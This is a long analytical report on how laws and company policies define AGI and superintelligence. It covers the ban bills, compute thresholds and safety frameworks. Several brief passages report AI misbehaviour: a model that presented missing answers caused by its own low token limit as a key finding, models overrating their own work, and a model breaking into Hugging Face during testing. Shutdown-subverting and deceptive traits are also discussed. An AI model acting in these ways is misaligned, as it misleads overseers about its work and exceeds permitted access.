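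The team also had a great deal of hardware. The agents produced 300 billion output tokens (units of text) on all the problems, which the programmer Simon Willison calculated would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of them, or roughly $6.5 million, which fits an OpenAI researcher's estimate of several million dollars. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in up to 880,000 hours, about 440 years of full-time human work. Perhaps no human team has ever spent that much effort on one approach to one problem, so some of the advantage may have come from effort rather than ability.

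OpenAI's staff chose the problem, decided which groups would try which approach and moved ideas between them, so one could fairly say that the company solved the problem, using its agents. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in November two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. They also relied heavily on AI, but with far more human direction.

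For a limit meant to prevent harm, the most useful unit to test is probably the largest team of AI copies that a developer can assemble from its model, software and chips. Testing one copy would understate what the developer can do, since it can turn one copy into thousands within hours. Counting the staff as well would overstate it, because any company would then become more "superintelligent" by hiring. Whichever unit is used, the Navier–Stokes system falls short of Bostrom's collective superintelligence, because it far outperformed existing institutions in only one field rather than across many.

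### Superhuman at proofs, unreliable at open-ended work

A much smaller team proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day, although no human yet fully understands it.

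Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, considers the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis a very bad sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him arguing that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but could be enriched further on the same production line. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

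Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case AI might prove the hardest theorems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

The most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade each result by hand against a rubric of what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the November 2026 study, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, settled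 for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give examples of these failures from an earlier round in *We tried to automate Epoch*. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment in October, set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. Claude Fable 5.1 drew a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having been given many examples of Epoch's style. Both models averaged 65% in that round, but Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have earned their points on the easier items. By then Epoch had dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

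Epoch is a single small research organisation, and a new human employee would also need time to learn its standards. Still, the pattern fits Understanding AI's suggestion that the models do best where a right answer exists and is easy to recognise. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the models differ even within that kind of work.

A system like this fails every broad definition of superintelligence. Whether that is reassuring depends on what drives progress in AI. If progress comes mostly from improving numbers that a computer can check, such as the speed of a training run, then Yudkowsky's worry is serious and breadth matters less than it seems. If it comes mostly from choosing which question to pursue, Epoch's results show a weakness in the skill that matters most. AI research involves both, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the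 proportions.

### An ordinary expert, copied a million times

Suppose a developer builds a system that matches a good expert in every field but is no better, then runs a million copies at ten times human speed. No copy surpasses the cleverest person at anything, so Good's definition excludes the system. Morris and colleagues would probably rate each copy at Level 3, Expert. Aguirre's minimum superintelligence also excludes the system, because he imagines copies that are better than the top expert and a hundred times faster. Together, though, the copies might well meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, depending on how well they work together.

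Every day this population would do about 240 million hours of expert work, or 120,000 working years. The usefulness of that work depends on whether something outside the population can catch its mistakes. In mathematics, Lean can check proofs, so a million copies could try a million approaches and keep the one that passes. In open-ended work, the copies would have to judge each other. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work suggests that they would share blind spots, so adding more reviewers of the same kind would not help much. Laboratory science lies between these cases because experiments expose errors, but slowly.

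A million copies of an AI system could outperform every institution in one field, but in another perform only like a very large, fast consultancy that is slightly too satisfied with its own work. A single verdict on the whole system would hide that difference.

### Weak at most things and still able to win

Suppose a system writes poor essays and bad legal advice but can break into almost any computer network, and could use that skill to overcome the institutions that would normally stop it. Nobody has built exactly this. The nearest real example is GPT-6 Astra, though it is strong at many things. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 100% on a test of building software attacks and, during testing, found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Google's browser. OpenAI restricts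 those abilities to a small group of vetted users.

Every definition that requires breadth excludes the imagined hacker. The Sanders and Casar bill might include it, since it also covers AI that could disempower humanity. Defenders of the broad definitions can argue that any system able to defeat human institutions would have to be broadly capable. Engineers would patch the flaw, companies would disconnect their networks and governments would send police to the data centre, and a system that couldn't anticipate these responses would probably lose.

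That argument fails if the attack is over before anyone responds, or if people supply the skills the system lacks. In the second case, the system looks more like a dangerous weapon than a superintelligence. A test based only on the ability to defeat institutions would also cover an engineered virus, which has no intelligence. It seems better to keep a separate rule for dangerous narrow abilities than to stretch "superintelligence" to include them.

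### One frontier model against the definitions

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good model to test because it leads on many benchmarks and Epoch has tried it on real work. It can also be tested against two definitions of AGI. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Business Standard, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ethan Mollick's working definition, in One Useful Thing, is AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He notes that his definition leaves out most actual jobs.

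| Definition | Does Fable 5.2 meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | No | It falls below Epoch's ordinary employee standard on some research work |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | Its scientific judgement is weaker than that of the best researchers |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | It greatly exceeds most people in many fields, but not in virtually all |
| Bostrom, collective form | No | A thousand copies wrote an operating system, but they do not far outdo institutions across very general domains |
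| Legg and Hutter | No verdict possible | Nobody can compute the score, and the formula has no cut-off |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | No | It is probably near Level 2 overall, with a few skills much higher |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, superintelligence | No | It is not vastly better at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Probably not | Its weights are fixed, so it should lose most of the 10% for storing long-term memories |
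| Aguirre, AGI | No | It is highly autonomous, but not at top expert level across roughly all intellectual tasks |
| Keep the Future Human, superintelligence | No | It does not outperform all human experts together |
| One Useful Thing, AGI | Almost | Mollick finds gaps within many tasks where it falls well behind people |
| OpenAI's Charter, AGI | Disputed | It does much valuable work, but people still have to check and repair the results |

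Fable 5.2 does not meet any of the definitions of superintelligence, so people who want to stop short of superintelligence could accept it. Whether it meets the definitions of AGI is much less clear, which is a problem for Aguirre, who would forbid AGI too.

Nearly every "no" in the table is due to the model's uneven abilities. Its lead over people is already large enough in some fields. If developers fixed the weak areas, several verdicts could change at about the same time, and a legislator who watched only for "nearly all tasks" would have little warning. The table also describes a public product, and public products lag behind what companies have. The model that solved Navier–Stokes was stronger than the one OpenAI released the same week.

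### Declarations and tests

Some industry leaders think that AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying that people may look back and date AGI to "about this time". OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials, according to Business Standard. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also called Astra AGI, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes that he had already announced AGI's arrival in March.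 Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, which does not make them wrong but is a reason to want a test that does not depend on anyone's impression.

The most demanding test would pit a system against teams of experts. This fits Aguirre's idea of outperforming collective expertise, and it avoids the mistake of comparing a machine that has every resource with a person who has none. There is a good case that the Navier–Stokes agents would pass it in mathematics. But because a contest needs a winner, organisers would tend to choose fields where success is easy to judge, and AI is already strongest in those fields. They would learn little from a good result about whether the system could run a hospital or negotiate a treaty, and assembling expert teams for hundreds of tasks that are harder to judge would be expensive.

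OpenAI's Charter instead uses performance on most economically valuable work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one attempt to measure this, the Remote Labor Index. Agents attempt paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and the automation rate is the share of projects where human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index launched, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. That is fast progress, but the rate is still far below a majority of projects.

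Different work tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments, though Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. On Epoch's own work, Astra was 17 points behind. A deeper problem with using economic value is that when AI makes a kind of work cheap, that work becomes a smaller part of the economy, and whatever people still do better becomes a larger part. AI could therefore take over one occupation after another without ever clearly doing "most" valuable work. A test based on economic value would also miss the imagined hacker, since breaking into networks is not a large part of the legal economy.

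Even on a fixed test, a model's score depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in an unfamiliar game with no instructions and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which erases its reasoning after each move, and 99.9% on a setup that let it keep that reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not regard even the higher score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

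Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. The companies needed a ruling because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Experts can weigh uneven abilities in a way that a benchmark can't. But the panel would have nothing to do until OpenAI made a formal declaration, and Brockman's remark to reporters was not one. A company could therefore avoid the consequences of reaching a threshold by not declaring it.

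*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, defines four milestones instead of a single moment. The first is the "superhuman coder". A company has one when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than its best engineer. The second is an AI that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, the third is one vastly better than that researcher, and the last is superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The early milestones give warning, and a company could check the first against its own records. But all the milestones before the last concern AI research, so a system could become dangerous in biology or persuasion without reaching any of them. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell which milestone a company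 had reached, because that depends on how fast its research would have gone without AI.

Forecasters need even more precise definitions, because someone must eventually decide who was right. A well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines the first general AI as a single system that can pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person, assemble a detailed model car from instructions, score highly on exam questions in many subjects, and solve interview-level programming problems. Anyone can check whether a system meets these conditions, which can't be changed afterwards to suit a new product. But setting them meant guessing years ahead which feats would matter. Multiple-choice exams turned out to be among the easier ones, and an AI that had proved the Riemann hypothesis would still not qualify if it couldn't assemble the model car.

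### Whether there is a moment of arrival

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no clear threshold marks the arrival of AGI. They contrast it with the first nuclear explosion, which nobody present could have mistaken for anything else. Shortly before they wrote, some commentators had called OpenAI's model o3 AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan did not find that absurd, but they took it as a sign that the concept was too loose to mark anything important.

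Their main argument is that a new general-purpose technology changes the economy only as companies reorganise around it, regulators adapt and people learn to use it, which they expect to take decades. The world would therefore not change on the day a model crossed some threshold, and people might agree on the date only long afterwards. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, and they think safety depends less on what a system can do than on what people allow it to control. If they are right, a rule that takes effect when AGI or superintelligence "arrives" would depend on an event that will never be visible.

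The usual reply is that a boundary can be vague, as it is for baldness, and still have clear cases on both sides. A spam filter is plainly not superintelligent, and the table above suggests that Fable 5.2 isn't either. A machine that led every science, outmanoeuvred every government and beat every team of experts plainly would be. Laws already deal with gradual changes by choosing a point, such as the voting age. People who want to avoid superintelligence can likewise set a limit well short of the unclear cases and accept that its exact position is somewhat arbitrary.

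This reply is good, but it works best when there is only one quantity to measure, as with baldness or age. AI systems have many abilities that improve at different rates, so there may be no single scale that ranks them by how close they are to superintelligence. A cautious line would need to cover several abilities at once. The blurred region can also be wide. Huang announced AGI in March 2026 and Brockman did in September, but in November Mollick wrote "almost" and Epoch found no model that met its employee standard. In those eight months the leading companies released several generations of models, so a developer could pass through the region while people were still arguing about where it began.

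Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow effects is weaker for superintelligence than for ordinary economic change, because a developer can use its own model in its own data centre without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. OpenAI had a proof of the Navier–Stokes result 88 hours after launching its agents, and one of its models broke into Hugging Face during a test before it had been released to the public. Their argument is still a strong objection to any rule that depends on someone declaring that superintelligence has arrived. A rule tied to particular measured abilities would not need such a declaration.

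## Thresholds written into laws and company rules

An inspector or a court must be able to tell whether a rule against superintelligence has been broken. Drink-driving law shows the options for writing such a rule. A legislator could ban driving by anyone less alert than most sober adults, anyone who cannot brake within a set time, anyone with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood, or anyone who could cause a fatal crash. Most legislatures rely mainly on the blood alcohol limit, which is only loosely connected to the harm but can be checked by a police officer at the roadside. A ban on anyone who could cause a fatal crash is closest to the harm, but it is useless in practice because it would cover almost every driver.

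Rules for AI use the same four kinds of test. A general-level test compares a system with people across many fields. An ability test checks whether a system can do a specific task, such as breaking into a computer network. An input test measures what went into the system, usually training compute. An effect test is based on what the system could do to the world, such as disempower humanity. An inspector can check an input from a company's records and an ability in a laboratory. To apply a general-level test, someone must choose the fields and the people to compare. Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so an effect test depends on a prediction.

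Many proposals combine several tests. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill that six members of the US House introduced in July 2026. The bill would set a company's audit requirements by its revenue and resources, and would let the commerce secretary suspend its work over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Company size is easy to measure, but a test based on it would miss a small group running a powerful model that someone else had trained.

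### Two wordings, three weeks apart

The prohibition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) uses all of these tests except the one on inputs. The bill's sponsors changed its central definition between announcing and introducing it.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September 2026, gave two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first covered any system whose mental abilities "match or exceed" those of people in "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covered any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

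The first part of that definition describes a weak form of AGI. A system only has to match people, "a broad range" can be far less than most fields, and the summary does not specify which humans count. Nearly every general-purpose chatbot on sale that September would probably qualify if the comparison were with an ordinary adult, because it can translate, summarise, answer exam questions and write simple programs at least as well. The strongest models would probably qualify even if a court compared each skill with a professional's. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and OpenAI's president thought the model might count as AGI.

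The sponsors' release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower definition. It covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", and also any AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity or strip it of control. Matching people is no longer enough, and "most" has replaced "a broad range". The release also drops the reference to individual tasks and the word "undermining", which could have covered a program that merely wrote effective propaganda.

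The new wording would probably exempt cheap chatbots, but lawyers could reasonably argue either way about the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 outperforms an ordinary adult in most university subjects, including law, medicine, physics and history, and writes better code. Epoch AI's tests found that it does not outperform a competent employee in most kinds of office work.

Even the narrower definition sets a much lower bar than Bostrom's. His 2014 definition requires a system to "greatly" exceed humans in virtually all domains. The bill requires only "most domains", which could mean 51% of them, and specifies no margin. The Act would forbid many systems that Bostrom would not call superintelligent. That is defensible if the aim is to stop early, but it weakens any claim that the ban leaves the rest of AI alone.

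The alternative test is whether a system has the power to disempower humanity, regardless of how its abilities compare with those of humans. The Los Angeles Times describes it as covering a system able to "plan and execute" this. A machine that only answered questions could plan a coup but would need people to execute it, so a court would have to decide whether help from its users counts. No public evidence suggests that any 2026 system meets this test.

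The table applies both versions of the general-level test, along with the bill's separate list of forbidden traits, to real and imagined systems from earlier sections. The next part explains the list.

| System | "Match or exceed" (3 September) | "Exceeds ... most domains" (23 September) | Forbidden traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | No, unless learning counts as modifying itself |
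| An ordinary free chatbot | Probably | Probably not | Perhaps, for deception |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Depends on which humans and which domains | Probably |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Depends on which humans and which domains | Yes, for hacking |
| A million copies of an ordinary expert | Yes | Only if "human" means an ordinary adult, or if the court counts the copies as one system | Probably, for speeding up AI research |
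| A system good only at hacking | No | No, though the disempowerment test might cover it | Yes |

### The precursor list

The bill also bans systems that show signs of approaching superintelligence. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six of them. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of the six, and a company's internal use counts as deployment.

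The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, had already promised to ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".

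These are ability tests, so they should be easier to apply than a comparison with humanity in general, but they differ greatly in how much they cover. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person if a user asks it to write a convincing lie. An agent that edits its own instruction file has arguably modified its own functions. Whether a system provides "uplift" depends on what a would-be weapon-maker could have done with a search engine and a textbook. The scope also depends on whether a court would read the list as complete or as a set of examples, because "could lead to" on its own might cover a better memory or a faster chip.

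In Reason in November, Del Schlangen objected that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories have today. Schlangen cited the sponsors' own press release, which said that AI models can already "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI". People could argue about what counts as "greatly" accelerating research, Schlangen wrote, but "automate" has no such qualifier to dispute.

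The objection is convincing on hacking, since nobody disputes that an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. It is less convincing on research. A court would start from the text of the law, not a press release, and the text refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development. If that means the whole process, current models would fall outside the first half of the phrase, because David Owen concluded in October that AI could not yet do it. If any part of the process is enough, ordinary coding assistants qualify. It is harder to argue that current models fall outside the second half. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research.

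The sponsors have said little that answers Schlangen directly, but their statements suggest that they want the bill to cover existing models. Casar said in the September release that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI in place of humans. He also told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. Under the bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might keep a model after removing the forbidden trait. This position is coherent, but finding flaws in software takes largely the same skill whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them, and a developer who removed that skill might ruin the model for programmers.

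Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement. According to Schlangen, the term appears only once in the text, without a definition, so the bill has to rely on the trait about automating research to cover it. Casar has since proposed a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement alone, and its drafters would need to define the term.

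### Prison sentences and vague words

The bill's penalties make precise wording more important. They include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", and Schlangen notes that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A person acts recklessly by knowingly taking a serious risk, so an engineer who suspected that a model might have a forbidden trait and carried on could be guilty.

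American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. If a law tested whether a machine "could lead to" superintelligence, judges would have to make a similar guess about a machine that nobody has built.

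Resistbot's petition to Congress, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's answer to complaints about vagueness. He argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent it may be too late to act. The first point is right, but under such laws an official body usually interprets the category before anyone goes to prison. In US drug law, for example, Congress set general criteria, such as a substance's potential for abuse, and officials use them to place named substances on lists. A prosecutor then only has to prove that the defendant sold something on the list.

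The proposed department could do the same for AI by publishing specific tests and the failing scores. Sanders and Casar would give it a board of scientific advisers, and companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Companies would then know what was expected of them. But officials often take months to add a drug to a list, and leading companies now release new models every few months.

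### Definition by effect in Britain

Miotti's group, ControlAI, wrote the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament. The bill covers AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In ControlAI's draft, *UK ASI Security Bill*, those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill does not compare AI with human intelligence.

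Under this wording, nobody has to decide whether a machine is better than the best novelist or how many fields make up "nearly all". The imagined hacker from the previous section would count if it could disable the police, while a system that was brilliant at mathematics but could do nothing else would not. The drawback is that a system could be legally "superintelligent" while being bad at nearly everything. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on how well the authorities are defended. A modest system could meet it if the police had weak computer security, then might stop meeting it after they upgraded their network.

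Sobel has also proposed an amendment to another law, with a different definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The "and" means a system must be able to do all three, which makes the definition much harder to satisfy. "Autonomously" would probably exclude a tool that was dangerous only when used by a hostile person, while the bill's definition could include such a tool.

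An inspector can't easily check any of this before the damage happens, so ControlAI added an input test. The draft bill covers "ASI precursor resources", which officials can measure by quantity, capacity or throughput. Chips and computing power are the obvious candidates. The effect definition would state what Parliament wants to prevent, and inspectors could check whether the resource limits were being met. The government does not support the bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government is open to narrower measures on national security.

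### Counting compute

Legislators use training compute more than any other input. An inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each can do 10^15 operations a second and is busy a third of the time, the total is about 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
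|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | 10^24 in total, or 10^23 in post-training | Prohibited |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's US bill, 2025 | 10^26 | The developer must enter a federal evaluation programme |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Prohibited |

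The EU AI Act allows companies to train general-purpose models with more than 10^25 FLOP but imposes extra duties on them. A company that does so must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The company can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the category because of its abilities or number of users. The Act counts all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

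A cap that prohibits training must be set correctly, because it has no second stage to correct a mistake. Aguirre's cap is 1,000 times that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023. MIRI's cap lies between the two, so it would forbid training another GPT-4 at the original scale. Aguirre's would permit a run about 50 times as large as GPT-4's.

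The draft MIRI agreement, which is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, would require monitoring of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and prohibit larger ones. It would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors can watch. Each H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a hidden group with 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10^22.

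Aguirre adds a second cap, of 10^20 operations a second, on the compute that runs a system, which is equivalent to 100,000 H100s working at full speed. Limiting this compute is a good idea in principle, because it restricts how many copies can work together, which a training cap does not, but 10^20 may not be low enough. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or some 410,000 a second. If each token took between 10^12 and 10^13 operations, a plausible range for a very large model, they needed between 4 × 10^17 and 4 × 10^18 operations a second. The text they read would add to that, and real chips fall well short of their full speed, but the team probably still fits well under the cap.

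### Why a fixed number drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, performance that first took C operations takes C ÷ r^t after t years. With r = 3, performance that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. A law that capped training at 10^26 FLOP would then allow developers to build models with the abilities it was meant to prevent.

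The rate is uncertain. In the most widely cited estimate, which Epoch AI published in 2024 using language models from the previous decade, the required compute halves about every eight months, or falls by nearly a factor of three a year. The plausible range for the halving time is five to 14 months. The table shows how different rates would affect a 10^26 threshold over three years.

| Time for required compute to halve | Total reduction in three years | Compute for the same ability |
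|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 147 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 4 months | 512 times | 2.0 × 10^23 |

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the central rate doubles. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before makes this assumption worth considering but doesn't establish it, because models also improve through larger budgets, longer post-training and better tools. Even at the central rate, the equivalent model would fall below the EU's 10^25 line within three years.

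As chips get cheaper, more companies can also afford to cross a fixed threshold, including companies whose models are no longer remarkable. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, perhaps two public models were above it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. An old threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models while missing efficient ones as capable as those it originally covered.

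Legislators can let someone else update a threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of Parliament, and a California state agency must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027 and recommend changes. The bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is much more rigid. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it in a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress opposed the change or didn't get to it, the old threshold could stay in place for years.

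A cap could instead fall automatically, by a factor of three a year for example, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller facilities. With 1,000 chips running at full speed, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes more than three years, while reaching 3.7 × 10^24 takes about six weeks. MIRI's draft tries to address the reason a cap would need to fall by also restricting research that makes training more efficient. That is consistent, but it means inspecting what people study and publish, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

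None of these repairs addresses capability that comes from running a model for longer or from better scaffolding. A training threshold is most useful for choosing which developers deserve a closer look, but it is a poor definition of the danger itself.

### What companies have promised themselves

The leading developers each publish a document that describes dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take when its models reach them. These documents include ability tests, and their thresholds for automated AI research are more specific than anything in S. 5493.

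The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI requires strong protection against theft for a High model. At Critical, it said it would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

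Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version of September 2025, also separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the "acceleration" level when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the "automation" level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, for about the same cost. The framework calls for stronger security around the model's weights at both levels, and at the automation level it calls for enough to resist hackers working for leading states. The company also reviews the safety case before it releases such a model or uses it widely inside Google.

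Anthropic changed its threshold in February 2026. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first level was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to improve security and argue in writing that it had identified and reduced the risks from misalignment. The threshold in the new version is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

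| Company | Threshold for research speed | Stated as a number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Two years of progress in one | 2 times |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A generation of models in a fifth of the time | 5 times, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, "acceleration" | Substantially faster than historical rates | none |

The thresholds differ enough that one laboratory could treat a level of automation as a warning while another treated it as ordinary progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the extra speed to AI. That would mean AI alone raised the speed to between 1.5 and 2 times the earlier rate, which is close to Anthropic's threshold and far from OpenAI's upper one. The comparison is rough, because METR used a later starting period than Anthropic's policy does and looked only at well-specified tasks.

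These numbers could replace the bill's vague "greatly accelerate". A statute could set the threshold at "twice as fast as in 2024" and name who measures it. The companies' thresholds have a different defect, because the companies control what happens after a threshold is crossed. According to Sanders's office, both companies promised to act when their safeguards fell behind, OpenAI to "halt further development" and Anthropic, in 2023, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", but neither had taken meaningful steps to back up its words. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in front. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

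Anthropic's argument has some merit, since other companies can keep developing the technology if one stops. But a threshold that binds a company only while its competitors respect it gives little protection in a race, when it would be needed most.

California has made these documents partly enforceable. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above 10^26 FLOP must publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds, and follow it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The companies still choose the thresholds. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

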